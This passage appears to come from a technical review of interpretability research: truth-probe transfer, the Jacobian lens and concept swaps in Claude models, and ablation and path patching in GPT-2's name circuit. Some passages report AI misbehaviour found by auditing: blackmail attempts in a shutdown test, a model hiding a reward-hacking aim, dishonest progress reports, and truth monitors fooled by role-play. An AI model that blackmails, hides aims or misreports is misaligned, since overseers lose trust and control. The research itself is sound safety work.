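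Bao and colleagues counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, which is a low bar. They also tested only one layer per model, chosen by the same rule that Bürger and colleagues used. For Llama-3.1-8B this was again layer 12, but Poulis and colleagues found good transfer to negated statements in later layers of the instruction-tuned version of that model. A weaker model may therefore have failed partly because the chosen layer was too early.

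Probes trained on both affirmative and negated statements transferred further. In Llama-3.1-8B, they worked on statements joined by "and" or "or", on questions about a supplied passage, and on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions from 57 subjects, where they generally did better than probes trained on MMLU itself. Putting wrongly answered examples in the prompt made almost no difference, so the probes responded to the final question and answer. They also depended on something the model had learned in training, because when Bao and colleagues gave the model random weights, the AUROC on held-out statements about animals fell from 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58.

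Another approach is to train one probe on many kinds of data. Poulis and colleagues report that *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) found that probes trained on a single task failed on others, but that training on more than 40 datasets improved transfer. Across eight datasets from unseen tasks, logistic regression averaged 69% accuracy, compared with 66% for the model's own evaluation of the answers. The paper calls this a positive signal for a universal boundary between true and false. The result shows that a shared component exists, but three percentage points is a small advantage for a probe trained on so much labelled data.

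Training a probe on varied data keeps it from relying on coincidences peculiar to one dataset, but can't help if unusual wording makes the information itself harder to read. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* by training and testing their probes on text altered in the same way. They added typos and stray punctuation, negated the statements, translated them into French and Spanish, or rearranged them into the word order of the *Star Wars* character Yoda. They measured how unfamiliar the altered text was by its perplexity, which rises as the model assigns lower probability to the tokens.

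In Llama 3.1 8B, linear probes, non-linear probes and the model's own true-or-false judgements all had an AUROC of at least 0.96 on Azaria and Mitchell's original statements. All three scores fell as perplexity rose, and similar declines appeared across ten models from four families. The decline also occurred on questions the model had answered correctly in their original form.

Haller and colleagues conclude that models' representations of truth are shallow and depend on how closely a statement resembles their training text. But the model's own judgements declined faster than the probes did, so the model may have parsed the garbled statements less accurately. That would lower every score, even if the model still encoded the facts correctly.

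### Whether the model's own answer is right

The experiments so far mostly concern statements that the model did not generate. Related work trains probes to predict whether an answer the model has just generated is correct. Such a probe could work without any representation of truth, for instance by detecting that a question is hard or that the model is uncertain. Bao and colleagues found that probes can transfer between the two tasks. They used probes trained on plain statements to filter Llama-3.1-8B's answers to trivia questions, which raised the share of correct answers from 55% to 64%. Filtering kept about 93% of the correct answers, but also about 65% of the wrong ones.

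Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, trained correctness probes on seven datasets, covering general knowledge, reading, biology and mathematics. Probes trained on the general knowledge datasets worked on each other's data, but those trained on biology and mathematics transferred poorly. Azizian and colleagues cite similar failures across question-answering datasets in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, by Orgad and others.

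Combining datasets did not solve this. When Azizian and colleagues trained a probe on six datasets and tested it on a seventh, it did substantially worse than a probe trained on the seventh. The best weighted sum they found of the six separate directions also fell short. A probe trained on all seven datasets did almost as well as separate probes, so a single boundary can work on several datasets it was trained on without generalizing to a new one. Six datasets are far fewer than 40, which may partly explain the contrast with *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*.

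Azizian and colleagues' title calls the directions orthogonal, which is a stronger claim than their measurements support. They count most pairs as near-orthogonal because their cosine similarity is below 0.5, but a cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees. Two random directions in this model's 3,584 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.02. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) reports smaller cosines for three other question sets, mostly below 0.17 and never above 0.31 in five models.

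The angle between two probes is also an indirect measure of how well they transfer. If two coordinates always have the same value, a probe that reads only the first is orthogonal to one that reads only the second, yet both classify statements identically. In Azizian and colleagues' data, similarity between directions explained about 35% of the variation in how well probes transferred. The transfer scores are better evidence that correctness probes are often task-specific. Poulis and colleagues mention an intermediate proposal by Ying and others, that models encode truth along a spectrum from general to specific.

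### Removing shortcuts from the labels

M R Bhandari and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, tried to improve transfer by changing what the probe predicts. A probe trained to predict correctness can rely on incidental features of the answers, such as length if wrong answers tend to be longer. They therefore appended the word "True" or "False" to each answer and trained the probe to predict whether that word was appropriate, meaning "True" after a correct answer or "False" after a wrong one. With all four combinations of correctness and appended word equally common, neither the answer nor the word predicts the label by itself.

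They trained small non-linear probes on TriviaQA only, then tested them on two other question sets, HaluEval and PopQA. PopQA asks mostly about obscure people and things. Each cell gives the AUROC of the four-combination probe, followed by that of an ordinary correctness probe:

| Model | TriviaQA | HaluEval | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2b | 0.76 / 0.77 | 0.74 / 0.65 | 0.65 / 0.54 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.69 / 0.75 | 0.71 / 0.69 | 0.68 / 0.64 |
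| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.73 / 0.62 | 0.68 / 0.61 | 0.57 / 0.59 |

For Gemma and Llama, the ordinary probe did better on TriviaQA and worse on the new datasets, as one would expect if it had relied on shortcuts. Qwen's results fit this explanation less well, because its ordinary probe was already much weaker on TriviaQA.

The balanced labels don't rule out every shortcut. If wrong answers are longer, a long answer followed by "False" usually counts as agreement, and so does a short answer followed by "True". Bhandari and colleagues acknowledge that a non-linear probe could learn this combination without detecting correctness. Linear probes can't combine the two features on their own. The best kind of linear probe on TriviaQA still scored between 0.63 and 0.70 on HaluEval and between 0.56 and 0.66 on PopQA, which is weaker evidence of transfer but less open to this shortcut. The two kinds of non-linear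 probe also read different tokens, so the labels may not explain the whole difference.

Mahadik and Skapars (2026) report in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* that deception and sycophancy probes transfer better when their input is limited to a few directions that distinguish harmful from harmless personas.

### The same statement later in a conversation

A transfer test normally changes the statements. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) kept the statements the same and changed what came before them. They gave Gemma 3 27B yes-or-no questions, wrote either "Yes" or "No" as the model's reply, and recorded the activation at that word. Because the researchers supplied the answer, the probe was applied to text that the model had read but not generated.

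Researchers trained a logistic regression probe on general questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, asked with no earlier conversation. The probe separated right from wrong answers cleanly. But when they told the model it was "opposite day" and gave two examples of reversed answers, the probe scored wrong answers above right ones. It may have learned to detect the answer the model was supposed to give, which is normally the true one.

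To remove this shortcut, Lampinen and colleagues added opposite-day prompts to the training data while keeping the factual labels. They then replayed two existing conversations, one in which a model discusses its own consciousness and another in which it explains the spiritual power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. The new probe still mostly ranked the right answer higher on general questions, but its ranking reversed on questions about the conversation's topic.

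Gemma's answers changed in a similar way. Its accuracy on questions about chakras fell from 78% to 0% after the chakra conversation, while accuracy on general questions was still 95%. The probe had therefore tracked what the model would say, even though its training set should have separated that from what is true.

Lampinen and colleagues attribute the change to role-play. When they replayed an argument between two copies of a model about whether the copies were conscious, the probe's ranking switched depending on which side was speaking. A science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun had very little effect. The conversations had a somewhat weaker effect on the 12B version of Gemma 3 and a small effect on the 4B version.

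The study covers only a few conversations. Questions about machine consciousness also have no agreed answers, though this is less of a problem for the questions about chakras. If the role-play account is right, Gemma's knowledge may be unchanged, and the direction may now mark what is true for the character. A monitor that checks whether a reply falls on the "true" side would then accept falsehoods that suit the role. Von Klinski and colleagues' lie detectors similarly missed the false claims of conspiracy theorists.

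## Swapping concepts that a lens reads, and the Jacobian lens

Transfer tests and lens readouts don't show whether a model uses what they find. For example, the English "flower" appears in Llama 2 before the model outputs a Chinese word, but the model may not use "flower" to produce that word. Swapping such a concept for another while the model runs can test this.

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) swapped concepts in three Anthropic models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. They used a new readout, the Jacobian lens, to find the directions to swap.

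### How the Jacobian lens works

Suppose someone adds a small vector δ to the residual stream after layer ℓ, at position t. The change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final vector at that position and, through attention, at later positions. If δ is small enough, the final vector at position t′ changes by approximately

(∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t) δ

The matrix in brackets is the Jacobian. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the i-th number in the final vector changes with the j-th number in the earlier vector.

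Every prompt and every pair of positions has its own Jacobian. Gurnee and colleagues average them into one matrix per layer:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t over t, t′ ≥ t and prompts

They used 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens, similar to the text that models learn from. The lens applies this matrix before the model's usual last steps:

p_ℓ = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

If J_ℓ is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, the Jacobian lens is the same as the logit lens. The two lenses agree closely in the last few layers, where J_ℓ approaches the identity.

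Averaging over prompts separates what a direction generally makes the model say from what it does in one prompt. Suppose a small step along some direction raises the logit for "eight" by 2 and the logit for "spider" by 1 in a prompt about legs. In two other prompts, about webs and phobias, the same step raises "spider" by 1 and doesn't affect "eight". From the first prompt alone, we would label the direction "eight". Averaged over all three, the step raises "spider" by 1 and "eight" by only 0.67, so we would label it "spider".

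Each row of W_U J_ℓ is one token's lens vector, a direction in the residual stream. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) shows that a small step in this direction raises the token's logit faster, on average across contexts, than a step in any other direction, once the linear parts of the final normalisation are folded into the unembedding.

### Exchanging "spider" for "ant"

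To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to work out that the animal is a spider. The word "spider" is in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the Jacobian lens ranks it highly in the middle layers. Gurnee and colleagues exchanged it for "ant" as follows:

1. Take the lens vectors for "spider" and "ant" at a given layer.
2. Find how much of each vector the residual stream contains. These two amounts are its coordinates.
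3. Exchange the two coordinates and leave everything perpendicular to both vectors as it was.
4. Do this at every token position across a range of layers, and let the run continue.

In symbols, if V has the two lens vectors as its columns and V⁺ is its pseudoinverse, the coordinates are c = V⁺h and the new state is

h_new = h + V(c_swapped − c)

The pseudoinverse is necessary because lens vectors often overlap. Suppose the vector for "spider" is (1, 0, 0), the one for "ant" is (0.6, 0.8, 0), and the state is (5.6, 0.8, 7). The state contains 5 times the "spider" vector and only 1 times the "ant" vector, but its dot product with the "ant" vector is 4, mostly because of the overlap. Exchanging the 5 and the 1 gives (4, 4, 7), with the third number unchanged.

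After the swap, the model's top answer changed from 8 to 6, the number of legs on an ant. This is more informative than an ablation that only stops the model from answering 8, because damage to the model could also do that but would be unlikely to produce 6.

A similar swap addressed the question that the Llama 2 readouts left open. Asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", the model answered 大 ("big"), and the lens showed the English words "big" and "bigger" in the middle layers. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped these for "long" and "longer", the answer became 长 ("long"), so the directions for the English words affected the Chinese answer. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, is more cautious in Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues' *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a set of invited reviews.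 He expects the vectors for an English word and its Chinese equivalent to be similar, in which case the swap may partly have changed the Chinese word directly.

In another example, the model had to continue a couplet that began "The soldier marched into the night". At the start of the second line, the lens showed "fight", and the line ended with "the coming fight". Swapping "fight" for "light" changed the ending to "morning light", so the planned rhyme also influenced the word before it.

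### Whether the concept acts before the answer

These examples could be unrepresentative, so Gurnee and colleagues also ran the swap on 50 factual prompts that each require one unstated intermediate concept. They replaced that concept with a random one from the same category. The answer matching the new concept became the model's top prediction in 54% of trials on Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

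The lens vector for "spider" might contain a little of "8", and the vector for "ant" a little of "6". The swap would then change the answer directly, without the model looking up how many legs an ant has. To check this, the researchers swapped either the intermediate concepts or the answers at different depths. If the concept swap worked only through a trace of the answer, both swaps should take effect at the same depth. In Sonnet 4.5, the concept swap took effect a median of about 17% earlier, which suggests that the model uses the concept before it has computed the answer.

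Arithmetic gives further evidence. For "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", the lens showed 21, 42 and 49 at successively later layers of Opus 4.5. The researchers then changed 21 and 42 without using the lens, by adding the difference between average activations from prompts with different intermediate values. Changing 21 altered the answer only at around 71% of the model's depth, and changing 42 did so at around 79%, about the depths at which the lens had first shown each number.

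In Sonnet 4.5, researchers swapped 63 in for different intermediate results of the calculation (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. Replacing 42 made 70 the top answer (63 + 7), and replacing 21 made it 133 (63 × 2 + 7). A direct push towards one particular answer would not explain both results. But swapping the 4 or the 17 had essentially no effect, so the first addition appears to take place in a form that the lens doesn't capture.

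Success also varied by subject. In one test, the researchers asked the model questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, and swapped the concept in each question for another of the same kind. Swapping "France" for "China", for instance, should change the model's answers about the capital, language and continent. The expected answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, including 42 of the 48 about countries but none of those about number words. Doubling the strength of the swap raised the total to 101. Most failures occurred where the original concept had been only weakly present in the lens.

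Gurnee and colleagues also compared lens vectors with directions computed from average activations. For each intermediate concept, they averaged the activations from prompts that implied it and subtracted the average over all the concepts. They split this direction into a part that up to 25 lens vectors could reproduce and a remainder. The lens part explained only about 10% to 15% of the direction's variance, but swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the remainder worked in 28%, and in only 6% when they held the concept's lens coordinates at their original values. Researchers often find truth directions by subtracting averages too, and here that method produced directions that identified the concept but consisted mostly of components with little effect on the answer.

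### The three lenses compared

Like the Jacobian lens, the logit lens and tuned lens assign a direction to each token, so Gurnee and colleagues could run the same tests on all three. They wrote six sets of prompts that required the model to work out a known intermediate concept. The sets covered two-step facts, associations, translation between languages, order of operations in arithmetic, rhymes and misspelled words. Every concept was a single token that appeared in neither the prompt nor the predicted output.

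A concept counted as recovered if it was among a lens's top *k* tokens at any layer, and a single score combined the results for many values of *k*. The Jacobian lens scored highest on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was small for two-step facts and associations and large for the other four sets. The tuned lens came last overall and recovered almost nothing for associations and rhymes.

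Recovery measures only what a lens can read out, so the researchers also intervened with each lens's vectors. On the two-step facts, ablating the Jacobian lens's vector for the intermediate concept changed the model's output about twice as much, measured by KL divergence, as ablating either other lens's vector. Swaps along Jacobian lens vectors also produced the intended answer substantially more often than swaps along the other lenses' vectors in all three models.

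The order was almost reversed for predicting the model's next token. The tuned lens was best at every depth, and the Jacobian lens was worse than even the logit lens through most of the network. One prompt required the model to think of Mars to reach the answer "red". The Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens showed only fragments of words until later layers, where it showed "Mars" and "red". The tuned lens ranked "red" first from 38% of the model's depth onward.

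This is because the tuned lens is trained to match the final prediction, so it favours "red" over "Mars". The intermediate concepts sometimes appeared in its list below the predicted outputs. The tuned lens did so badly on the association and rhyme sets because the next token there was only a full stop or a line break.

Nanda explains that a regression from an early layer to the last one finds everything that tends to follow when "basketball" is present, including ideas that later layers derive from it. A Jacobian measures the effect of an increase in "basketball" too small to set off that further processing. He also notes that versions of the Jacobian lens that count only effects on the current token did just slightly better than the logit lens in these tests, so much of the measured advantage seems to come from including later tokens. Later tokens can matter because a model may represent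 a concept well before it would output the word.

The comparison also revealed a weakness in the tuned lens at early layers. Its matrix hardly changed the activations there, and nearly all its advantage over the logit lens came from the vector it adds, which is the same for every input. This strengthens the suspicion that the common words Gupta and colleagues found in early layers came from the tuned lens and not from the model's predictions, although the two studies examined different models.

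### A readable "Spanish" that only some tasks use

Most of the swaps so far changed a concept that the model needed for its answer. Gurnee and colleagues also tested a concept that was readable whatever the task. They gave Sonnet 4.5 short passages whose language was obvious but never named, and set four kinds of task: naming the language, answering a question that depends on it, continuing the passage, and detecting a switch to another language. They then exchanged the lens coordinates for the passage's language and another one at every token of the question. With a Spanish passage and a swap to French, the results were:

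| Task | Answer without the swap | Answer with the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage switches language | Yes | Yes |

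For the last task, the researchers inserted a French sentence into the Spanish text. The model still detected the inserted sentence, even though the swap had changed "Spanish" to "French" in the lens coordinates.

Across eight passages, the name of the language appeared in the lens at similar rates in all four kinds of task. Swapping it changed the answer in essentially every trial where the model had to name the language or reason from it, but had little effect on continuing the text or detecting a switch. This is the clearest case so far of information that is decodable but unused, and reading the lens alone would not have revealed it.

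The model must still use some information about the language to write fluent Spanish. The swap altered only one pair of directions at the question tokens and left the passage in Spanish, so the model could draw on other directions or on earlier positions. Calling the "Spanish" in the readout unused therefore means only that this copy of the information doesn't affect these tasks.

A model can also use information that doesn't appear in the lens, so an empty readout doesn't show that the information is missing or unused. When Sonnet 4.5 continues a text with lines of fixed width, it breaks the lines at roughly the right column, so it must keep track of their length. Yet no numbers appeared in the lens, and a swap that turned counts in the forties into counts in the sixties didn't move the line break. When the model was asked how long a line was, numbers did appear in the lens. It answered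 "46", and the same swap changed the answer to "65". When asked for only the first letter of the number, it answered "F" without the swap and "S" with it.

Gurnee and colleagues tested how widely this division applies by removing the ten most active lens directions at every position, except those for words the model was about to say. Doing this across a wide range of layers reduced accuracy on two-step factual questions to nearly zero. Accuracy was almost unchanged on multiple-choice exams, sentiment classification and finding an answer in a supplied text. On maths problems, accuracy fell much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered at once, presumably because the written steps replaced some of the internal ones.

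These results led the researchers to describe the readable concepts as a workspace for flexible reasoning. Anthropic's July 2026 summary, *A global workspace in language models*, compares these concepts to the brain activity that people can describe and control, but the study takes no position on whether models have subjective experience.

### Searching for what a model leaves unsaid

The lens can show concepts nobody thought to look for, which makes it attractive for auditing a model's behaviour. In one test scenario, Sonnet 4.5 worked as an email assistant and found out that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. Before the model had written anything, the lens showed "leverage" and "scandal" as the model read the emails, but also "fake" and "fictional".

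Gurnee and colleagues ablated the directions for words of the second kind, such as "fake", "scenario" and "simulation". The share of responses that called the situation a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from none to 13 in 180. They conclude that recognising the test was one reason the model behaved well, though it still refused in most runs. Nanda suggests a simpler possibility, that the ablation stopped the model from writing words like "test", which then changed the rest of its reasoning. He still expects the internal recognition to have some effect, because the model never attempted blackmail without the ablation, even in runs where it didn't mention a test.

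The researchers also examined a model that others had trained to exploit biases in reward models, which score a model's answers during training, and to hide this aim. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared among the lens's top 25 tokens even for unrelated questions such as "What is 17 times 23?". They never appeared in a comparison model without the hidden aim, and the logit lens found neither word. Nanda was impressed by this result but unsure how far it would generalise, since narrow training can make a model's training subject show up in every context.

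An automated auditor used the lens to assess 18 claims about what Opus 4.6 had been computing in six transcripts. On four transcripts it did about as well as an auditor using a natural-language autoencoder, a more expensive tool that describes activations in sentences. It did worse on the other two, scoring 4.5 out of 10 against 10.0 on a transcript about cheating for reward, and 6.0 against 9.9 on one where the model unexpectedly replied in Russian. The comparison is biased towards the autoencoder, because the researchers took the correct answers from an earlier study that used it.

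The most direct evidence that such words can matter comes from a training experiment. Gurnee and colleagues interrupted Haiku 4.5 during tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it only on written reflections about ethical principles. They never asked for reflections in the later tests. One test put the model in situations where an agent had invented a software bug, then asked for a progress report. On a dishonesty scale from 0 to 1, the average score fell from 0.25 to 0.07 after training. Ablating the lens directions for 176 words related to ethics and reflection raised the trained model's score to 0.22 but left the original model's at 0.25. On a second test, of deceptive role-play, ablation reversed less of the improvement.

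### Nanda's replication

Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia built a Jacobian lens for Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. They used 25 prompts, since the original study found that as few as ten were enough to beat the other lenses. They had to write their own test sets to suit the model's abilities, so their results are not exactly comparable with the original study's.

The translation and misspelling tests replicated for both reading and swapping. Nanda also counts the association test as a success despite its low scores, because the test accepted only one word per prompt and related words ranked highly. Swaps had a weak positive effect on what the model reported when asked to think of something.

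On two-step facts, swapping the intermediate concept had some effect, but swapping the answer always worked better. We would expect this if the vector for "France" changed the answer only because it resembles the vector for "Paris". Nanda suspects that the facts were too easy and included many closely related pairs like this one. The rhyme and arithmetic results did not replicate, which he thinks may be due to experimenter error or a weaker model.

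Nanda nevertheless considers the core claims replicated and finds the evidence for some kind of working memory convincing. For Qwen, the swaps on translation and misspellings support that view. The two-step swaps don't yet show that Qwen uses the intermediate concept before it computes the answer, which is what the depth comparison was meant to show for Claude.

He sees the lens mainly as a source of hypotheses. It can lead an investigator to an explanation they hadn't considered, for example that a model is treating some search results as an attempt to manipulate it. But he expects it to miss important things and give many false positives, so confirming a hypothesis would take other evidence. He also expects its errors to matter more for interventions than for reading. An imprecise vector removes only part of a concept, and strengthening the intervention to compensate also magnifies the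 error.

Nanda's own example used Qwen, whose vocabulary has single tokens for Chinese phrases such as "what does this mean". These tokens appeared in the lens's output after ambiguous sentences, including puns and lines of poetry. Steering against them made the model less likely to recognise a pun, but ablating them had little effect. Nanda calls the finding preliminary, partly because it is hard to rule out that the steering simply disrupted the model.

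### Words of several tokens and noisy early layers

The Jacobian lens has one vector per token, so it can't represent a concept that takes several tokens. "Photosynthesis" appears only as "phot". Gurnee and colleagues tried to solve this with a variant, the template lens. For each word, they averaged the activations at the end of passages that the word would naturally complete, then adjusted for the average and spread of activations over all words. Using these vectors to replace "Tchaikovsky" with "Beethoven" changed the model's answer about a composer's nationality from Russian to German. The template lens worked about equally well for words of one to four tokens, while the Jacobian lens got much worse as words got longer. However, the template lens sometimes skipped ahead to the answer, as the tuned lens does.

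Even when every word is readable, the lens gives only a list. It may show "spider", "legs" and "eight", for example, but not how the model relates them. Some lists make no sense to a human reader.

The lens is also useful only in part of the network. Barez and colleagues put the most informative range at about 38% to 92% of the depth of Claude Sonnet 4.5. In later layers, the readout mostly shows the word the model is about to produce. In earlier layers, the readout is noisy, and Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether these layers lack such concepts or hold them in a form the lens can't read.

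Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, offer a mathematical reason why the lens might fail there. They treat the average of the model's present and future final states as a function f of one earlier vector h. The best straight-line approximation to f, in the least-squares sense, has the slope

W* = Cov(f(h), h) Cov(h)⁻¹

If h follows a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, the average Jacobian of f equals W*. With other distributions, the two can differ. For example, if f(x) = x³ and x is 0 half the time and 2 the other half, the average slope is (0 + 12) / 2 = 6, while the best-fitting straight line has a slope of 8 / 2 = 4.

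The lens therefore has two sources of error. No single matrix can reproduce f, because f is nonlinear, and the averaged Jacobian isn't the best matrix when activations are not Gaussian. Yan and colleagues found that in Qwen3-8B both errors are largest in early layers and shrink towards the output. This makes it more likely that the lens causes the noise, but does not show that early layers contain concepts that a better lens could find.

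The Gaussian result, in which an averaged Jacobian and a regression are the same thing, need not conflict with Nanda's explanation, because its derivation treats the future output as depending on only one vector. In a transformer, the output also depends on vectors at other positions. The Jacobian holds these fixed but a regression doesn't, so a regression can attribute to the first vector information that the others supply. The tuned lens also has a different target, the next-token distribution at the current position.

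Yan and colleagues also measured how much each pair of positions contributes to the average, using the squared size of its Jacobian. A small share of pairs accounts for most of the total. Some of these pairs link a position to itself or to a close neighbour, which mainly helps to predict the next few tokens. Others involve a few positions that influence many later ones or receive information from many earlier ones. Building the lens from only the top 10% to 20% of positions significantly improved its recovery of intermediate concepts. Yan and colleagues also tried to separate next-token prediction from concept recovery by removing the Jacobians that link a position to itself, or by keeping only those, but the two abilities improved or declined together.

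## Removing and replacing attention heads

Direct logit attribution measures what a head adds to a token's logit, but not how the model would answer without that head. Researchers test this by changing the head's output during a run. In the earlier example with Anna and Ben, deleting the fourth head could cut the gap between the names from 4.0 to 1.0, although its direct contribution was zero. The result depends on what replaces the head's output and on which later components can respond to the change.

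### What to put in a head's place

Suppose one part of a head's output makes names in general more likely, and another part favours "Mary" over "John". Zero ablation removes both. Without the first, the model might predict "the" instead of a name, which would reveal little about how it chooses between the two names.

Mean ablation keeps whatever is the same across the prompts used for the average and removes whatever varies. If every prompt calls for a name but the names differ, the averaged output still favours names in general but no longer favours "Mary". The average may still be a value that the head never produces. For example, a head that outputs 1 on half the prompts and −1 on the other half has an average of zero.

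Resample ablation replaces the head's output with its output on one other prompt, so the replacement is always a value the head produces. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, bases all its evaluations on such replacements. Resample ablation is activation patching in one direction, inserting an activation from a prompt that lacks the relevant information into a run that would otherwise succeed.

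All three ablations test whether heads are necessary for a behaviour, while patching heads from a successful run into a failing one tests whether they are sufficient to restore it. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) caution in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* that restoring the behaviour doesn't prove the patched heads could do the task alone, because the rest of the model is still running.

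Researchers often test a whole circuit, meaning a set of components and connections that they think produces a behaviour. They can then change either the circuit or everything outside it. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list the four combinations:

| Prompt | Change | Expected result if the circuit is right |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Ablate the circuit | The behaviour disappears |
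| Original | Ablate everything else | The behaviour remains |
| Corrupted | Restore the circuit | The behaviour returns |
| Corrupted | Restore everything else | The behaviour stays absent |

### Direct effects and quick estimates

After an ordinary ablation or patch, every later component recomputes its output from the changed residual stream. The result is therefore the head's total effect, through all routes. Path patching, which Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Interpretability in the Wild*, measures the effect along one route, from a sender head to a chosen receiver:

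1. Run the model on the original prompt and on a second prompt, and save every head's output.
2. Run the original prompt again with the sender's output from the second prompt, holding all other heads at their original outputs. Record what reaches the receiver, which can be another head's query, key or value, or the final residual stream.
3. Run the original prompt once more, changing only the receiver's input to the recorded value. Let everything after the receiver respond, and measure the output.

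In the Anna and Ben example, the path from the fourth head to the final residual stream has no effect, while its path to the first head, which needs the fourth head's information, accounts for the whole drop of 3.0. Wang and colleagues let the MLP blocks respond in step 2, so their "direct" effect, unlike direct logit attribution, includes routes through those blocks. In *HydraHead*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026) use "direct effect" differently, for the result of activation patching, which would be right only if later components could not respond.

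Patching heads one at a time takes a separate run for each, and a large model has thousands. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once:

estimated effect of head h = (z_new − z_h) · ∂m/∂z_h

Here z_h is the head's output, z_new is its replacement, and m is the quantity of interest, such as the gap between two logits. The gradient ∂m/∂z_h is the rate at which m changes when the head's output changes slightly, and one backward pass computes it for every head.

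The estimate is exact if m depends linearly on the head's output z. If m = 2z and z goes from 3 to 1, the estimate is (1 − 3) × 2 = −4, which is correct. But suppose m equals z up to a maximum of 2. At z = 3 the gradient is zero, so the estimated effect is zero, although lowering z to 1 reduces m from 2 to 1.

The techniques answer different questions:

| Technique | Question | Effect |
|---|---|---|
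| Zero ablation | Is the head's whole output necessary? | Total |
| Mean ablation | Is the part that varies between prompts necessary? | Total |
| Resample ablation | Is the part that differs from another prompt necessary? | Total |
| Patching into a failing run | Is the head's output sufficient to restore the behaviour? | Total |
| Path patching | How much does the head affect one receiver? | Direct |
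| Attribution patching | Roughly what would patching the head do? | Total, estimated |
| Direct logit attribution | How much does the head add to a logit? | Direct, without intervention |

### How GPT-2 chooses between two names

The best-known application of these techniques is Wang and colleagues' study of GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads. They gave the model unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, not "John", the subject. GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and the average gap between the two logits was 3.56.

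The researchers took replacement activations from the same sentences with three unrelated names, so that no name occurred twice and no answer was right. This preserved the grammar. Averaging over the original sentences would also have preserved the information that a name was repeated, because every one of them repeats a name.

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output, path-patching each head at the last token to the final residual stream. They found three heads, which they called name mover heads, whose replacement sharply reduced the gap. These heads gave "Mary" an average attention weight of 0.59, and the more they attended to a name, the more they wrote in the direction of its logit. To check that the heads copy names in general, the researchers passed 1,000 name tokens through each head's value and output matrices and then the unembedding. The input name was among the top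 five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

Wang and colleagues next looked for what directs the name movers to "Mary". Path patching into the name movers' queries identified four earlier heads. When the researchers replaced the signal from these four, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". They therefore called the four S-inhibition heads, with S for subject.

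An S-inhibition head could signal either which name to avoid or which position to avoid. To test these separately, the researchers swapped the first two names, so that the sentence began "When John and Mary", and patched the S-inhibition heads' outputs from this run into the original one. The name to avoid was still "John", but the position to avoid was now that of "Mary" in the original. The gap went from 3.55 to −0.99, so the model preferred "John". When they kept the position but used unrelated names, the gap fell only to 2.45. Reversing both signals gave −3.16. Position therefore matters more than the name, and neither the attention patterns nor the logits would have shown this.

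One step earlier, the researchers found four heads that supply this signal at the second "John". Two attend to the first "John", and two attend to the token after it. The second pair behave as induction heads on random repeated text, but here their output marks where the first "John" is rather than predicting the next token, so a head's behaviour on random tokens doesn't fully show its role in a particular sentence. Replacing all four heads' outputs with those from sentences where the position differed had at least 88% of the effect of patching the S-inhibition heads. Changing the names but not the positions had less than 8%.

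Along with heads found through other routes, this made 26:

| Type of head | Number | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the next position |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | Attend from the second "John" to the first and signal the repetition |
| Induction | 4 | Signal the same thing by attending to the token after the first "John" |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Move the signal to the last position and turn the name movers away from "John" |
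| Name mover | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Copy the name when the regular name movers are missing |

The circuit covers only attention heads. The model could still do the task when any one MLP block other than the first was removed, but not when all the MLP blocks after the first were removed, so those later blocks contribute something the circuit doesn't explain.

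### Testing the circuit

Wang and colleagues set three tests for a circuit. Let F be the average logit gap, M the whole model and C the circuit. To measure F for C, they mean-ablate everything outside C.

*Faithfulness* requires F(C), measured with the circuit alone, to be close to F(M), measured with the full model. The gap was 3.10 with the circuit alone and 3.56 with the full model, so the circuit recovered 87% of it.

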